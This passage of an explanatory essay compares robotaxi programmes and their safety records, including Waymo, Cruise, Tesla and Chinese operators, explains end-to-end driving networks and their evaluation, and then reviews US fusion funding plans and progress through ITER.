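Waymo clearly had better technology than Uber, whose cars were still struggling with simple routes in 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. The evidence that Waymo's technology was also better than Cruise's is weaker, because nobody has published a comparison of the two companies' crash rates on the same streets by the same method. A Waymo might have recognised the woman under the Cruise car, but no public test has shown whether it would.

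Cruise's conduct made a large difference, because California regulators were responding to what the company told them as well as to what its car did. Waymo kept its permits after its car hit the child in Santa Monica in January 2026, and it is a party to the NTSB's ongoing inquiry. But the child's injuries were minor, so the cases differ in severity as well as in candour. When California found Waymo's freeway driving dangerous that November, it restricted only the freeways. Perhaps Cruise would have received a similarly narrow order if it had described the dragging on the first day.

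Luck is hard to dismiss as an explanation for what happened to Cruise, though it does not explain how the company responded afterwards. If the two companies had been equally likely per mile to encounter a woman thrown into their lane, the mileage above would give Cruise about a 40% chance of being the one that did.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for Uber's fatal crash in March 2018. Its cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by then. At the human rate of one death per 92 million miles, the chance of a death over that distance was about 3%, and having a safety driver should have made it lower.

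A comparison of four companies cannot separate the effects of an early start, a rich parent and better technology. Waymo had all three, and they reinforced one another. Alphabet's money gave Waymo years to improve its software, and the improvement gave Alphabet a reason to keep funding it.

### Baidu, Pony.ai, WeRide and Zoox

Four other operators provide a partial check. The figures are the companies' own, from the autumn of 2025.

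| Operator | Work began | Who pays | Scale in autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go | 2013 | Baidu, the Chinese search company | More than 250,000 driverless rides a week; 22 cities, some still with safety drivers |
| Pony.ai | 2016 | Investors including Toyota; stock-market listing in 2024 | 961 robotaxis, with a target of 3,000 by the end of 2026 |
| WeRide | 2017 | Investors; stock-market listing in 2024 | About 750 robotaxis, including driverless service in Abu Dhabi |
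| Zoox | 2014 | Amazon, which bought it in 2020 for a reported $1.2 billion | Free rides in parts of Las Vegas; selected riders in San Francisco |

Apollo Go was then giving about as many rides a week as Waymo had reported that spring. An early start can't have been necessary, because Pony.ai began in the same year as Argo, and WeRide began a year later. A rich parent company wasn't necessary either, since neither Pony.ai nor WeRide has one.

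Chinese companies needed less money. Pony.ai lost about $275 million in 2024, roughly a tenth of what Cruise lost in 2023. Baidu says its newest robotaxi costs less than $30,000 to build, about a fifth of the estimate for one of Waymo's Jaguars. Lower wages and cheaper cars let a Chinese company survive on funding that would have kept Cruise going for only a few months. The ability to bear losses may still matter, but it depends on how much a company spends as well as how much it has, so a company can improve it by cutting costs, even without a generous owner.

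Pony.ai also shows that a company can survive losing a permit. California suspended its driverless testing permit in late 2021 after one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. In 2022 the state also revoked its permit for supervised testing because it had not properly monitored its safety drivers' records. Pony.ai carried on in China. Its case was much milder than Cruise's, as nobody was hurt in the California crash, but it also had other cities where it could keep operating, while Cruise stopped everywhere.

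The Chinese companies are a weaker test of conduct and safety, because they work under different regulators and publish much less about crashes than companies in California must. All four operators have also survived, and a fair test would include programmes that closed in China.

Zoox is the closest match to Waymo in funding, and its owner, Amazon, can afford losses indefinitely. Zoox's car has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company needed federal exemptions before it could operate commercially, unlike companies that use ordinary cars. Eleven years after it started and five years after Amazon bought it, Zoox had only just begun carrying the public and was not yet charging fares.

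## Tesla and driving learned end to end from data

Waymo, Zoox and the Chinese operators all put lidar on their cars, but Tesla does not. Its robotaxis rely on eight cameras and a neural network that Tesla trains on recordings from the cars it has sold. If this approach works, better driving depends mainly on more recordings and computing power, both of which money can buy.

### From four modules to one network

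The older design splits driving into four jobs. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path that avoids those places and obeys traffic rules. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Separate teams can build and test each module. After a crash, engineers can read what passed between the modules and usually tell which one failed.

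The weakness of a modular system is that each module has only what the previous one passes on. In Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, for example, the prediction module lost the record of the woman's earlier movements each time the perception module reclassified her. Waymo's school bus fault was also a problem between modules, caused by a new prediction method interacting with an old planning rule.

End-to-end learning replaces the separate modules with one neural network that learns to turn sensor input into driving decisions. The network can use any detail in the image that affects the driving, such as which way a pedestrian is facing, even if no engineer thought to list it. But engineers can't fix a mistake by editing a rule. If the car passes stopped school buses, they have to collect more examples of drivers stopping for buses, retrain the network and check that nothing else has got worse.

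The idea dates back to at least the end of the 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network to steer a van from a camera. Bojarski and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, did the same at the chipmaker Nvidia with about 72 hours of recorded driving. They reported that their car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey. They counted each human intervention as six seconds, so that is about one intervention every five minutes.

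Early in 2024, Tesla switched city-street driving in Full Self-Driving (FSD), its supervised driving software, to an end-to-end neural network. Tesla says the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

An end-to-end network can also have readable parts. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), Hu, Yang and colleagues built UniAD, a system with separate sections for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning. They trained the sections together, so errors in the final plan could be used to adjust all of them. They tested UniAD on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its planned positions one, two and three seconds ahead were on average 1.03 metres from where the human driver went, compared with 2.11 metres for an earlier camera-based system. The share of plans that would have hit something was 0.31%, compared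 with 0.71% for the earlier system.

### How a network learns from recordings

Tesla's customers generate far more driving footage than the company could store, so it first has to choose what to keep. In 2021 Karpathy told a computer-vision conference that his team at Tesla had written 221 triggers, conditions that make a customer's car save a clip. One was a disagreement between the camera and the radar that Teslas still had. After seven rounds of collecting clips, retraining and looking for new faults, the team had a million ten-second clips.

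The size of the fleet matters most for rare events. One federal inquiry into FSD covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Assuming each is driven 11,000 miles a year, together they travel about 35 billion miles. In the earlier example of 1,000 kinds of difficult situation, each occurring once in a billion miles, Tesla's customers would meet every kind about 35 times a year. In Waymo's roughly 300 million driverless miles so far, only about a quarter of them would have come up at all.

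A clip reaches Tesla only if a trigger goes off, though, and it is hard to write a trigger for something the software doesn't recognise. If the cameras miss a hazard, a driver who brakes hard for it will probably set off a trigger, but one who gets past it by luck, without noticing it, probably won't.

Engineers then train the network to imitate people. It receives a few seconds of video, the car's speed and the intended route, and outputs a path. The training program measures the gap between this path and the one the human driver took, and reduces it by adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training the network to output a single path can fail when drivers make different choices. If half the drivers pass a stopped van on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average error runs into the van. Engineers therefore usually have the network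 output several possible paths, each with a probability.

A bigger problem with imitation appears only when the network drives by itself. People mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so few training clips show a car drifting towards the kerb. After a small steering error, the next image is slightly unlike the training data, which makes another error more likely, and the errors can accumulate.

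*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a network's mistakes can compound. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each decision while the car is in situations familiar from the training data, and T the number of decisions in a drive. If the network recovers from each mistake at once, the expected number of bad decisions is εT. In the worst case, it never recovers, so a mistake at decision t makes the remaining T − t decisions bad too. The expected total over the drive is then about εT²/2.

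Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 decisions, so on average the network makes 0.06 bad decisions if it always recovers from a mistake, and 180 if every decision after the first mistake is also bad. Real networks fall somewhere in between, but the error rate on recordings can't show where, because it is the same in both cases.

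The remedy is to train the network on its own mistakes. Pomerleau shifted his camera images sideways and taught the network to steer back. Nvidia's team mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the main one for the same purpose. At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018). Their network could drive a real car only after they added artificial examples of the car in bad positions and penalties for collisions. When a supervising driver takes over, the recording also shows both the network's mistake and how to recover from it.

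In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator, a program scores the result, for example by deducting points for collisions and for leaving the road, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined this with imitation of more than 100,000 miles of Waymo's urban driving. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the data covered, but in the hardest situations, adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38%. That is a substantial gain from one method, but only about a fifth of a "nine" in Karpathy's sense, which requires a 90% cut.

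### Why recorded drives can mislead

The easiest way to test a driving network is an open-loop test, which compares the path it plans from a recording with the path the human driver took, as in the UniAD paper. The car in the recording follows the human's path whatever the network outputs, so errors never compound and other drivers never react to them. In a closed-loop test, the network controls a car in a simulator or on the road, so its decisions affect what happens next.

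A network can also score well on open-loop tests without using any information about the road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the car goes straight in about 74% of the nuScenes data, so a network can do well there by continuing whatever the car was already doing.

This makes it difficult to interpret the results of EMMA, a much more ambitious system. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Waymo built it on Google's general AI model Gemini, and described it in *EMMA*. It takes in camera images and a written route instruction, then writes out the planned path as text. Its best version had an average error of 0.29 metres on nuScenes. In the same comparison, a network that received only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, had an average error of 0.35 metres. (The averaging method differs from the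 one behind UniAD's 1.03 metres, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.)

EMMA, which is built on one of the world's most capable AI systems, beat a blind model by six centimetres. That margin is a poor measure of how much better EMMA drives, because the test contains too few moments in which seeing matters. On Waymo's internal data, EMMA's planning improved by 6.7% when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path. The researchers acknowledge that EMMA can process only a few images at a time, uses no lidar or radar, and needs a lot of computing power.

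Open-loop tests can rank systems in the wrong order. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on a large set of recorded drives and in simulation. Learned planners reproduced the recordings better, but a planner that used hand-written rules drove better in the simulator.

### Whether data and compute can buy driving

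Researchers have found that language models improve predictably with size, training data and computing power. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in driving models at Waymo. They trained models of different sizes on up to 500,000 hours of driving. The models used a description of the scene instead of raw video to forecast what other road users would do and plan the car's path.

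Performance improved with computing power according to a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute reduced the error by the same percentage. Closed-loop results also improved. This is compatible with the warnings about open-loop scores, which can be misleading for comparing different designs but can still be a fair guide to whether a bigger version of the same design drives better.

The study also found that as the compute budget grows, the size of the model should grow 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. If training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, ten times the compute calls for a model about four times as large and about 2.5 times the data. Tesla's unmatched supply of recordings may therefore be less of an advantage than it appears. At 25 mph, 500,000 hours is 12.5 million miles, which Tesla's customers cover in about three hours on the assumption above.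 Yet Tesla did not carry passengers with nobody else in the car until more than five years after Waymo opened that kind of service to the public.

Under a power law, each additional nine of reliability also takes more compute than the last. If failures fell with the square root of compute, for example, each nine would take 100 times as much compute as the one before. Nobody has published the relationship between compute and crashes on real roads, so the actual multiple could be much lower or higher.

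More recent work supports this. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that reasons in words about the scene before planning a path. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version without the reasoning, and it had at least a quarter fewer close encounters in simulation. Planning improved consistently as the researchers scaled the model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. In January 2026 Nvidia released a version with 10 billion parameters for other companies to build on.

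The British company Wayve shows what the method can do without Tesla's fleet. Two Cambridge PhD students founded it in 2017 to use machine learning for the whole driving task, relying mainly on camera data. It had raised about $1.3 billion by May 2024 and raised another $1.5 billion in February 2026. In 2025 it tested its driving software in more than 500 cities without programming it specifically for any of them. Uber began offering robotaxis with Wayve's software in London in September 2026, and Nissan and Stellantis plan to use the software in cars they sell to the public.

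Software that attempts to drive almost anywhere has become fairly cheap to build. A company could do it with one-tenth of the money that went into Cruise, whereas in 2016 no company had done it, however much it spent. Progress in self-driving therefore depends more on data and compute than it did. But a test in 500 cities with someone ready to take over is a long way from driverless service in one of them, and there is less evidence that data and compute alone can provide the reliability that driverless service requires.

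### The computer in the car

Unlike a language model, which can run in a data centre, a car's driving network has to run on board, because the car can't depend on a phone connection in an emergency. Hardware 3, Tesla's 2019 computer, uses about 72 watts. Each of its two chips can read about 68 gigabytes a second from memory, and the cameras record 36 frames a second. If the network used every parameter for every frame, a chip could read at most 1.9 gigabytes per frame. At one byte per parameter, that limits the network to about 1.9 billion parameters, even if the chip did nothing else.

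This limit is a problem if the best way to improve a network is to make it larger. Tesla says version 15 of FSD will have roughly ten times more parameters than earlier versions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Early builds with about 40% of the planned improvements were running on the robotaxis in September 2026. There are no published parameter counts for these versions, so outsiders can't check the claim. By the Waymo study's ratio, a model ten times larger would need about 4.6 times the data and 46 times the training compute, though Tesla's design may scale differently.

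Engineers can fit a larger network into the same computer by storing each parameter in fewer bits, or by running only part of the network on each frame. They can also train a large model in a data centre and use it to teach a small one, which is how Nvidia suggests using its own 10-billion-parameter model. All of these help, but the car still has to run a smaller model than the best one the company can train.

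The obvious alternative is a bigger computer, which is expensive for private cars. Spending an extra $1,000 on each of 3.2 million cars would cost $3.2 billion, not including installation. In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace Hardware 3 in the cars of customers who had bought FSD. Power is a smaller problem. An electric car that uses 250 watt-hours a mile draws about 6 kilowatts at 25 mph, so a computer that drew a full kilowatt would shorten its city range by about a seventh.

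A robotaxi spreads the cost of its computer over many rides. At Waymo's rate of 130 rides a week, a car that lasts five years gives about 34,000 rides, so a $1,000 computer adds about three cents to each. The limit therefore affects Tesla's plan to make its customers' existing cars driverless far more than it affects the robotaxi service.

### Tesla's robotaxi service

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, its mid-sized electric SUV, and an employee supervising in each car. It gave its first rides without an employee in the car in January 2026, and in September it added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

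| Date | Miles with no monitor in the car | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| January 22, 2026 | Count begins | – |
| July 22 | 380,000 | 2,000 |
| September 3 | 1 million | 14,000 |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | 47,000 |
| October 25 | 3.6 million | 75,000 |

The figure most often repeated in October, 3.3 million, came from a running counter on Tesla's website a few days after the 18th, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). The growth is fast, but the October rate was only about a fifth of Waymo's in California alone.

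Tesla had 1,306 cars registered for driverless use in Texas in mid-November, then added 201 in one day and passed Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). A registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Tesla had 970 cars registered on October 25, so 75,000 miles a day comes to about 77 miles per car, or three hours of driving at 25 mph. Either many cars were idle or most worked short days.

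In early December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised rides or earlier testing. The total is plausible either way. If it excludes supervised miles, the fleet must have averaged about 167,000 miles a day since October 25, a little over twice its rate that week. That is possible because Tesla had added hundreds of cars and moved to round-the-clock service. If it includes the 2.1 million supervised miles Tesla had reported by July, the fleet needed to average only about 112,000 a day.

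The service grew much more slowly than Musk had forecast. Before the launch he had called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere", unlike Waymo's city-by-city method. In July 2026, according to The Standard (2026), Tesla's head of vehicle engineering said the company was expanding city by city to meet local rules. The finance chief added that Tesla was working through "kinks" in software and operations with a small fleet before deploying more cars. Waymo went through the same steps, one after another.

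Tesla seems to have expanded faster than Waymo. It reached Dallas and Houston three months after its first driverless rides in Austin, and by November it was running without monitors in eight areas of Texas and Florida. Waymo needed three years and eight months to open a second city to everyone. But Tesla started later, with better machine learning, in states with few restrictions, and often in outlying districts. It still has a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area.

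Tesla's robotaxi service was also more limited than its coverage map suggested. A Reuters reporter in Dallas spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Engadget also reports that Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely, a practice Waymo says it avoids on American roads. Two of the cars crashed at low speed in Austin while remote staff were driving them, one into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade.

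### The safety report and the federal inquiries

Tesla's service performed badly during the supervised period, even with a trained employee in each car. Tesla reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compares this with Tesla's own estimate that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. California counts even slight contact as a collision, and Waymo's rate there was about a third of Tesla's. But 14 crashes is a small sample, and most of them were minor.

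Tesla's record since it removed the monitors looks much better. Its safety report for the 3.1 million miles to October 18 lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists struck. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 collisions with injuries, 4.1 with an airbag deployment and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

These three zeros are not equally strong evidence. If Tesla's cars were as dangerous as its human benchmark, the chance of no injury collisions would be about 1 in 9,000, and the chance of no airbag deployments about 1 in 60. The chance of hitting no pedestrian or cyclist would be 59%, so that zero is almost no evidence that the cars are safer than the benchmark.

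The injury result depends on the benchmark. At the 2013 national rate for reported injuries, human drivers would cause about 2.4 injuries in 3.1 million miles, not 9.1. Much of the difference could be justified, because city streets have more crashes than the average road and some injuries are never reported to police. But at the national rate, a car no safer than a human driver would have a 9% chance of causing no injuries over that distance, which is too high to rule out luck.

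Tesla also counts an injury only when the robotaxi made the first contact, as Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains. The rule excluded a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. There is an argument for leaving out such crashes, but only if the human benchmark does too. The same rule would have removed most of the Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined.

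NHTSA has five matters open, or recently opened, that bear on Tesla's driving software:

| Opened | Subject | Cars | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024; upgraded March 2026 | Whether FSD notices that glare, dust or similar conditions have degraded the cameras, and warns the driver in time | 3.2 million | Software, with a supervising driver |
| August 2025 | Late crash reports | Not stated | – |
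| October 2025 | Running red lights and entering the opposite lane | 2.88 million | Software, with a supervising driver |
| September 2026 | How Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards | About 1,000 | Software alone |
| October 2026 | Petition alleging that robotaxis speed in school zones | About 1,000 | Software alone |

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 as it moved to camera-only driving. NHTSA has linked nine crashes to poor visibility, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that in several of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. Nine crashes is a small number among millions of cars, but it includes only the crashes that regulators know about and is not a crash rate.

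According to NHTSA, the inquiry into red lights began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Both inquiries concern supervised driving in private cars, so they are indirect evidence about robotaxis, which run related software in a small operating domain.

The evidence in the two driverless cases is much thinner. The school-zone petition is based on three videos and a handful of incidents, none of them crashes, and NHTSA (2026) has not yet decided whether to investigate. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) gives a deadline of about January 21, 2027 for that decision. But crash statistics miss faults like speeding past a school, as they did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

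The late reports matter because these figures all come mainly from Tesla's own data. Tesla told NHTSA (2025) that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. A letter from Senator Markey's office raises a different concern, that Tesla's figures for supervised driving miss crashes that destroy the car's transmitter, because they depend on the car sending a report. That would leave out some of the worst crashes, and could also keep them out of the clips the network learns from.

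### Fleet data against sensors and maps

Tesla has many ordinary recordings from cheap sensors, while Waymo has far fewer recordings from better sensors, together with detailed maps. Fleet data helps when the cameras have a clear view but the software responds incorrectly, whereas lidar and radar help when the cameras have no clear view, as in the low-visibility crashes.

Waymo's school bus and flooding recalls suggest that the first problem is common even with good sensors. Both companies have also had trouble with closed roads. A Tesla driver who hit a parked patrol car inside a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 told police that he had been asleep with FSD on, though investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes that same autumn, despite their lidar and maps. Collecting examples of every odd closure from a large fleet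 might help more than adding another sensor.

The strongest argument for extra sensors is that they could catch what cameras miss in rare cases, but such failures are too rare to measure over a few million miles in Texas and Florida. Only 113,000 of Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles were in rain. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the robotaxis also stay off freeways, and that the four crashes of Cybercabs in driverless service all happened at about 5 mph or less. In Tesla's supervised high-speed tests, a Cybercab hit another vehicle on a Philadelphia highway at about 53 mph. So nobody yet knows how Tesla's cars would do without a driver in the places where Waymo has had the most trouble.

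Tesla has shown that cameras and a learned network are enough to run a driverless taxi service on city streets in mild weather, which some critics of the camera-only approach doubted. It has not shown that such a service is as safe as Waymo's. It is also unclear whether fleet data was decisive, since Tesla had more computing power and better methods in 2026 than Waymo had in 2020.

Cost may matter as much as safety in deciding between the two designs. Tesla has begun offering the Cybercab to selected private buyers at $29,990, plus a monthly subscription. Even if each one cost Tesla that much, a car that gave 34,000 rides would cost less than $1 per ride, compared with a little under $2 for Waymo's Ojai and over $4 for the Jaguar. Waymo would have to cut the price of its sensors further to match that. Tesla would still need to be as safe as Waymo without those sensors.

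A comparison of deaths is years away. At its late October rate, Tesla would need about ten years to drive the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, though its fleet is growing fast enough to shorten that considerably. A comparison of injuries could come within months if Tesla published every injury crash involving its robotaxis, no matter who hit whom, along with a benchmark for human drivers that counts crashes the same way.

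## Fusion energy: the 1976 funding plan and the private boom

Self-driving cars arrived late despite generous investment. Fusion power is also late, but many of its supporters say this is because governments never paid for it. A fusion plant would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, and nobody has built one. In 1976 the US government published a plan that gave a date for the first plant at each of several levels of funding. We can therefore compare the progress the planners expected at each level with what the country spent and how its machines performed.

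### What a fusion plant needs

The easiest fusion reaction combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to produce helium and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when extremely hot. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons, and it would lose its heat to any solid wall it touched. Magnetic fusion uses magnets to hold a thin plasma away from the walls, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial fusion crushes a tiny fuel pellet, usually with lasers, so quickly that some of the fuel fuses before it flies apart.

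Progress depends on the triple product, which is the plasma's temperature multiplied by its density and its confinement time, a measure of how slowly it loses heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that a magnetically confined plasma can keep itself hot without outside heating at a triple product of about 2.9 × 10²¹ (particles per cubic metre × kiloelectronvolts × seconds). The best temperature for this is about 160 million °C. At that temperature and a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, the plasma would need a confinement time of about two seconds. Engineers can trade density against confinement time, but the temperature has to stay within a fairly narrow range.

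Claims about "net energy" can refer to different quantities. Fuel gain is the fusion energy divided by the energy the fuel absorbs. Scientific gain is the fusion energy divided by all the heating energy or laser light that enters the machine, and scientific breakeven is a scientific gain of 1. Neither gain accounts for the electricity needed to run the heaters or lasers, or the losses in turning heat into electricity.

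Suppose the heating system turns a share h of its electricity into heat for the plasma, and the turbines turn a share e of all the heat that comes out into electricity. With a scientific gain of Q, each unit of electricity that the plant uses on heating leaves it with

e × h × (Q + 1) − 1

units to sell. If h is 50% and e is 40%, the plant needs a gain of 4 just to power its own heaters, and at a gain of 20 it sells 3.2 units for each one it uses. Wurzel and Hsu think practical plants will probably need a gain of at least 20 for magnetic fusion and 100 for inertial fusion.

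### Five levels of funding

*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), then the federal agency for energy research, set out five funding paths, called Logics, leading to a demonstration plant that commercial builders could copy. Its costs are in 1978 dollars and would be about five times as high at today's prices.

| Path | Policy | Average per year | Busiest year | Total from 1978 | Plant starts |
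|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Steady research at an arbitrary level | No budget given | – | – | "Might never be built" |
| Logic II | Projects wait until funds are available | $580 million | $855 million | $16.2 billion | 2005 |
| Logic III | Projects start when the science justifies them | $740 million | $1.04 billion | $15.5 billion | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Many problems tackled at once | $920 million | $1.33 billion | $14.8 billion | 1993 |
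| Logic V | All reasonable requests met immediately | $1.55 billion | $2.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 1990 |

The faster paths would have cost less in total up to Logic IV, because each extra year meant paying for laboratories and staff. Moving from Logic II to Logic IV would have saved 12 years and $1.5 billion. Logic V would have saved only three more years and cost $5.4 billion more. On these figures, the United States had a strong case for Logic IV, provided Congress could accept the annual bills and the physics worked as hoped.

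The planners allowed for uncertainty in the physics. Logic III's date of 1998 assumed fair results. With the same policy, the plant would start in 1995 on optimistic assumptions and in 2005 on pessimistic ones. If the results were poor, the plan gave no date, and managers were to reassess in 1982. The ten-year range between the optimistic and pessimistic dates was almost as large as the difference between Logic II and Logic IV.

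### What the United States spent

OTA, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published the actual budgets with price indices for each type of spending. Converted into 1978 dollars, they compare with the plan as follows:

| Fiscal year | Actual | Logic II | Logic III | Logic IV | Logic V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $332 million | $303 million | $410 million | $437 million | $650 million |
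| 1984 | $264 million | $413 million | $648 million | $1,013 million | $1,829 million |
| 1986 | $181 million | $506 million | $794 million | $1,132 million | $1,303 million |

The United States spent slightly more than Logic II required in 1978 and 1979, then fell below it in 1980 and never caught up. From 1978 to 1986 it spent about 73% of the Logic II budget and less than half of the Logic III budget. The gap then widened. The 1994 budget was $344 million, or about $150 million in 1978 prices (American Institute of Physics [AIP], 1994). Logic II had called for $689 million that year.

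Congress set a faster schedule in a 1980 law, with a target of 2000 for a demonstration plant, but did not then provide the money, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a history written for Congress. In 1979, officials had estimated that a plant in 1995 would cost $12.1 billion and a plant in 2000 would cost $11.9 billion, both in 1981 dollars. The earlier plant needed more than $1 billion in some years, while the later one needed at most $700 million a year. Rowberg thinks these annual costs were probably the main reason the government did not choose the 1995 schedule.

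### Was fusion late because it was underfunded?

The Daily Kos blog post *1978 Proposal for fusion energy funding vs. actual* (2013) blames conservative policies going back to the Reagan administration for slashing the fusion budget. The timing is slightly wrong. Rowberg points out that Reagan did not cut his requests for fusion until the 1986 budget, and that funding adjusted for inflation had started to decline in the late 1970s. But the general claim has some expert support. Stephen Dean, who chaired the 1976 planning group, later led the advocacy group Fusion Power Associates. Its notice *Two Historic Fusion Documents Published* (2001) says the country never provided the money or intermediate machines that the schedules required.

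That is true, and by the plan's own reasoning, a country that spent less than Logic II called for should not have expected a plant by 2005. But the plan was a projection made before anyone had run a large tokamak, so we can't learn from it what would have happened if Congress had funded it.

A better test is the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, the one big step in the plan that Congress funded. According to Rowberg, Congress expected it to give the first major demonstration of scientific breakeven. TFTR first ran in December 1982, about 18 months behind the plan, and began using a full deuterium–tritium mixture in 1993. Its best scientific gain was 0.27. JET, a European tokamak of the same generation, reached 0.64 in 1997.

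One cause of the shortfall was physics that the planners had not foreseen. In 1976, experiments heated plasmas with particle beams of about 0.3 megawatts, while the planners thought a reactor might need 100 megawatts. In the early 1980s, researchers found that the confinement time, which measures how well a plasma holds its heat, falls as the heating power rises, so each extra megawatt achieves less than the last. In 1982, a German team also discovered that a tokamak plasma can switch into a state that holds its heat about twice as long. Nobody had predicted this state, and ITER's design now relies on it. Dean and colleagues had warned in a 1974 government report that they could be certain when extrapolating over large factors only if they knew the physics of heat loss.

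Under Logic III, the government would have decided in 1979, before any of these discoveries, whether to build the next machine after TFTR. With more money, the Americans might have built a larger machine to a design that could not reach its target. They might also have learned about the problem a few years earlier, since researchers found it by heating a big plasma. There is no way to tell from the budgets which effect would have been larger.

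American budgets also leave out most of the world's fusion work. In 1984, by OTA's figures, Europe spent $298 million and Japan $251 million, on top of America's $468 million. The total, about $570 million in 1978 prices, falls between Logic II and Logic III. If progress depended only on money, the three programmes should have been on course for a plant in about 2000. They duplicated some work, since each built a large tokamak, and the comparison depends on exchange rates. But official expectations were already getting worse while combined spending was at this level. The 1980 law had allowed 20 years, and by 1984 the Department of Energy was telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away.

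Underfunding probably explains why the United States built no successor to TFTR. Congress or the Department of Energy cancelled two proposed machines in the 1990s. But underfunding does not explain why TFTR itself missed breakeven, a problem that a successor built in the 1980s would have had to solve first.

### Twenty-six years of fast progress, then a pause

Measured by the triple product, fusion research improved extremely quickly for a quarter of a century. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compile the published results:

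| Year | Machine | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The triple product rose by a factor of about 40,000 in 26 years, doubling about every 20 months. But it is an imperfect measure. TFTR holds the tokamak record because its plasma was extremely hot, yet JET reached a higher gain two years later with a lower triple product.

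No tokamak has beaten the 1995 figure. JET ran again on deuterium and tritium in 2021 and 2023 and released a record 69 megajoules in one pulse, but its operators were preparing for its successor, not trying for a higher gain. Larger machines hold heat longer, and the next step after JET was a much larger machine that no country wanted to pay for alone.

### ITER

That machine is ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which left in 1998 and returned in 2003. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, though it will not generate electricity.

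When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first plasma to come in 2016. In 2016 they moved that date to December 2025 and set 2035 for full operation with deuterium and tritium. In 2024 the project proposed starting research in 2034 and reaching full operation in 2039, four years later than previously planned, at an extra cost of about €5 billion. The total cost is now generally estimated at more than €20 billion. The 2034 date is not directly comparable with 2025, because the earlier plan was for a brief trial with an incomplete machine.

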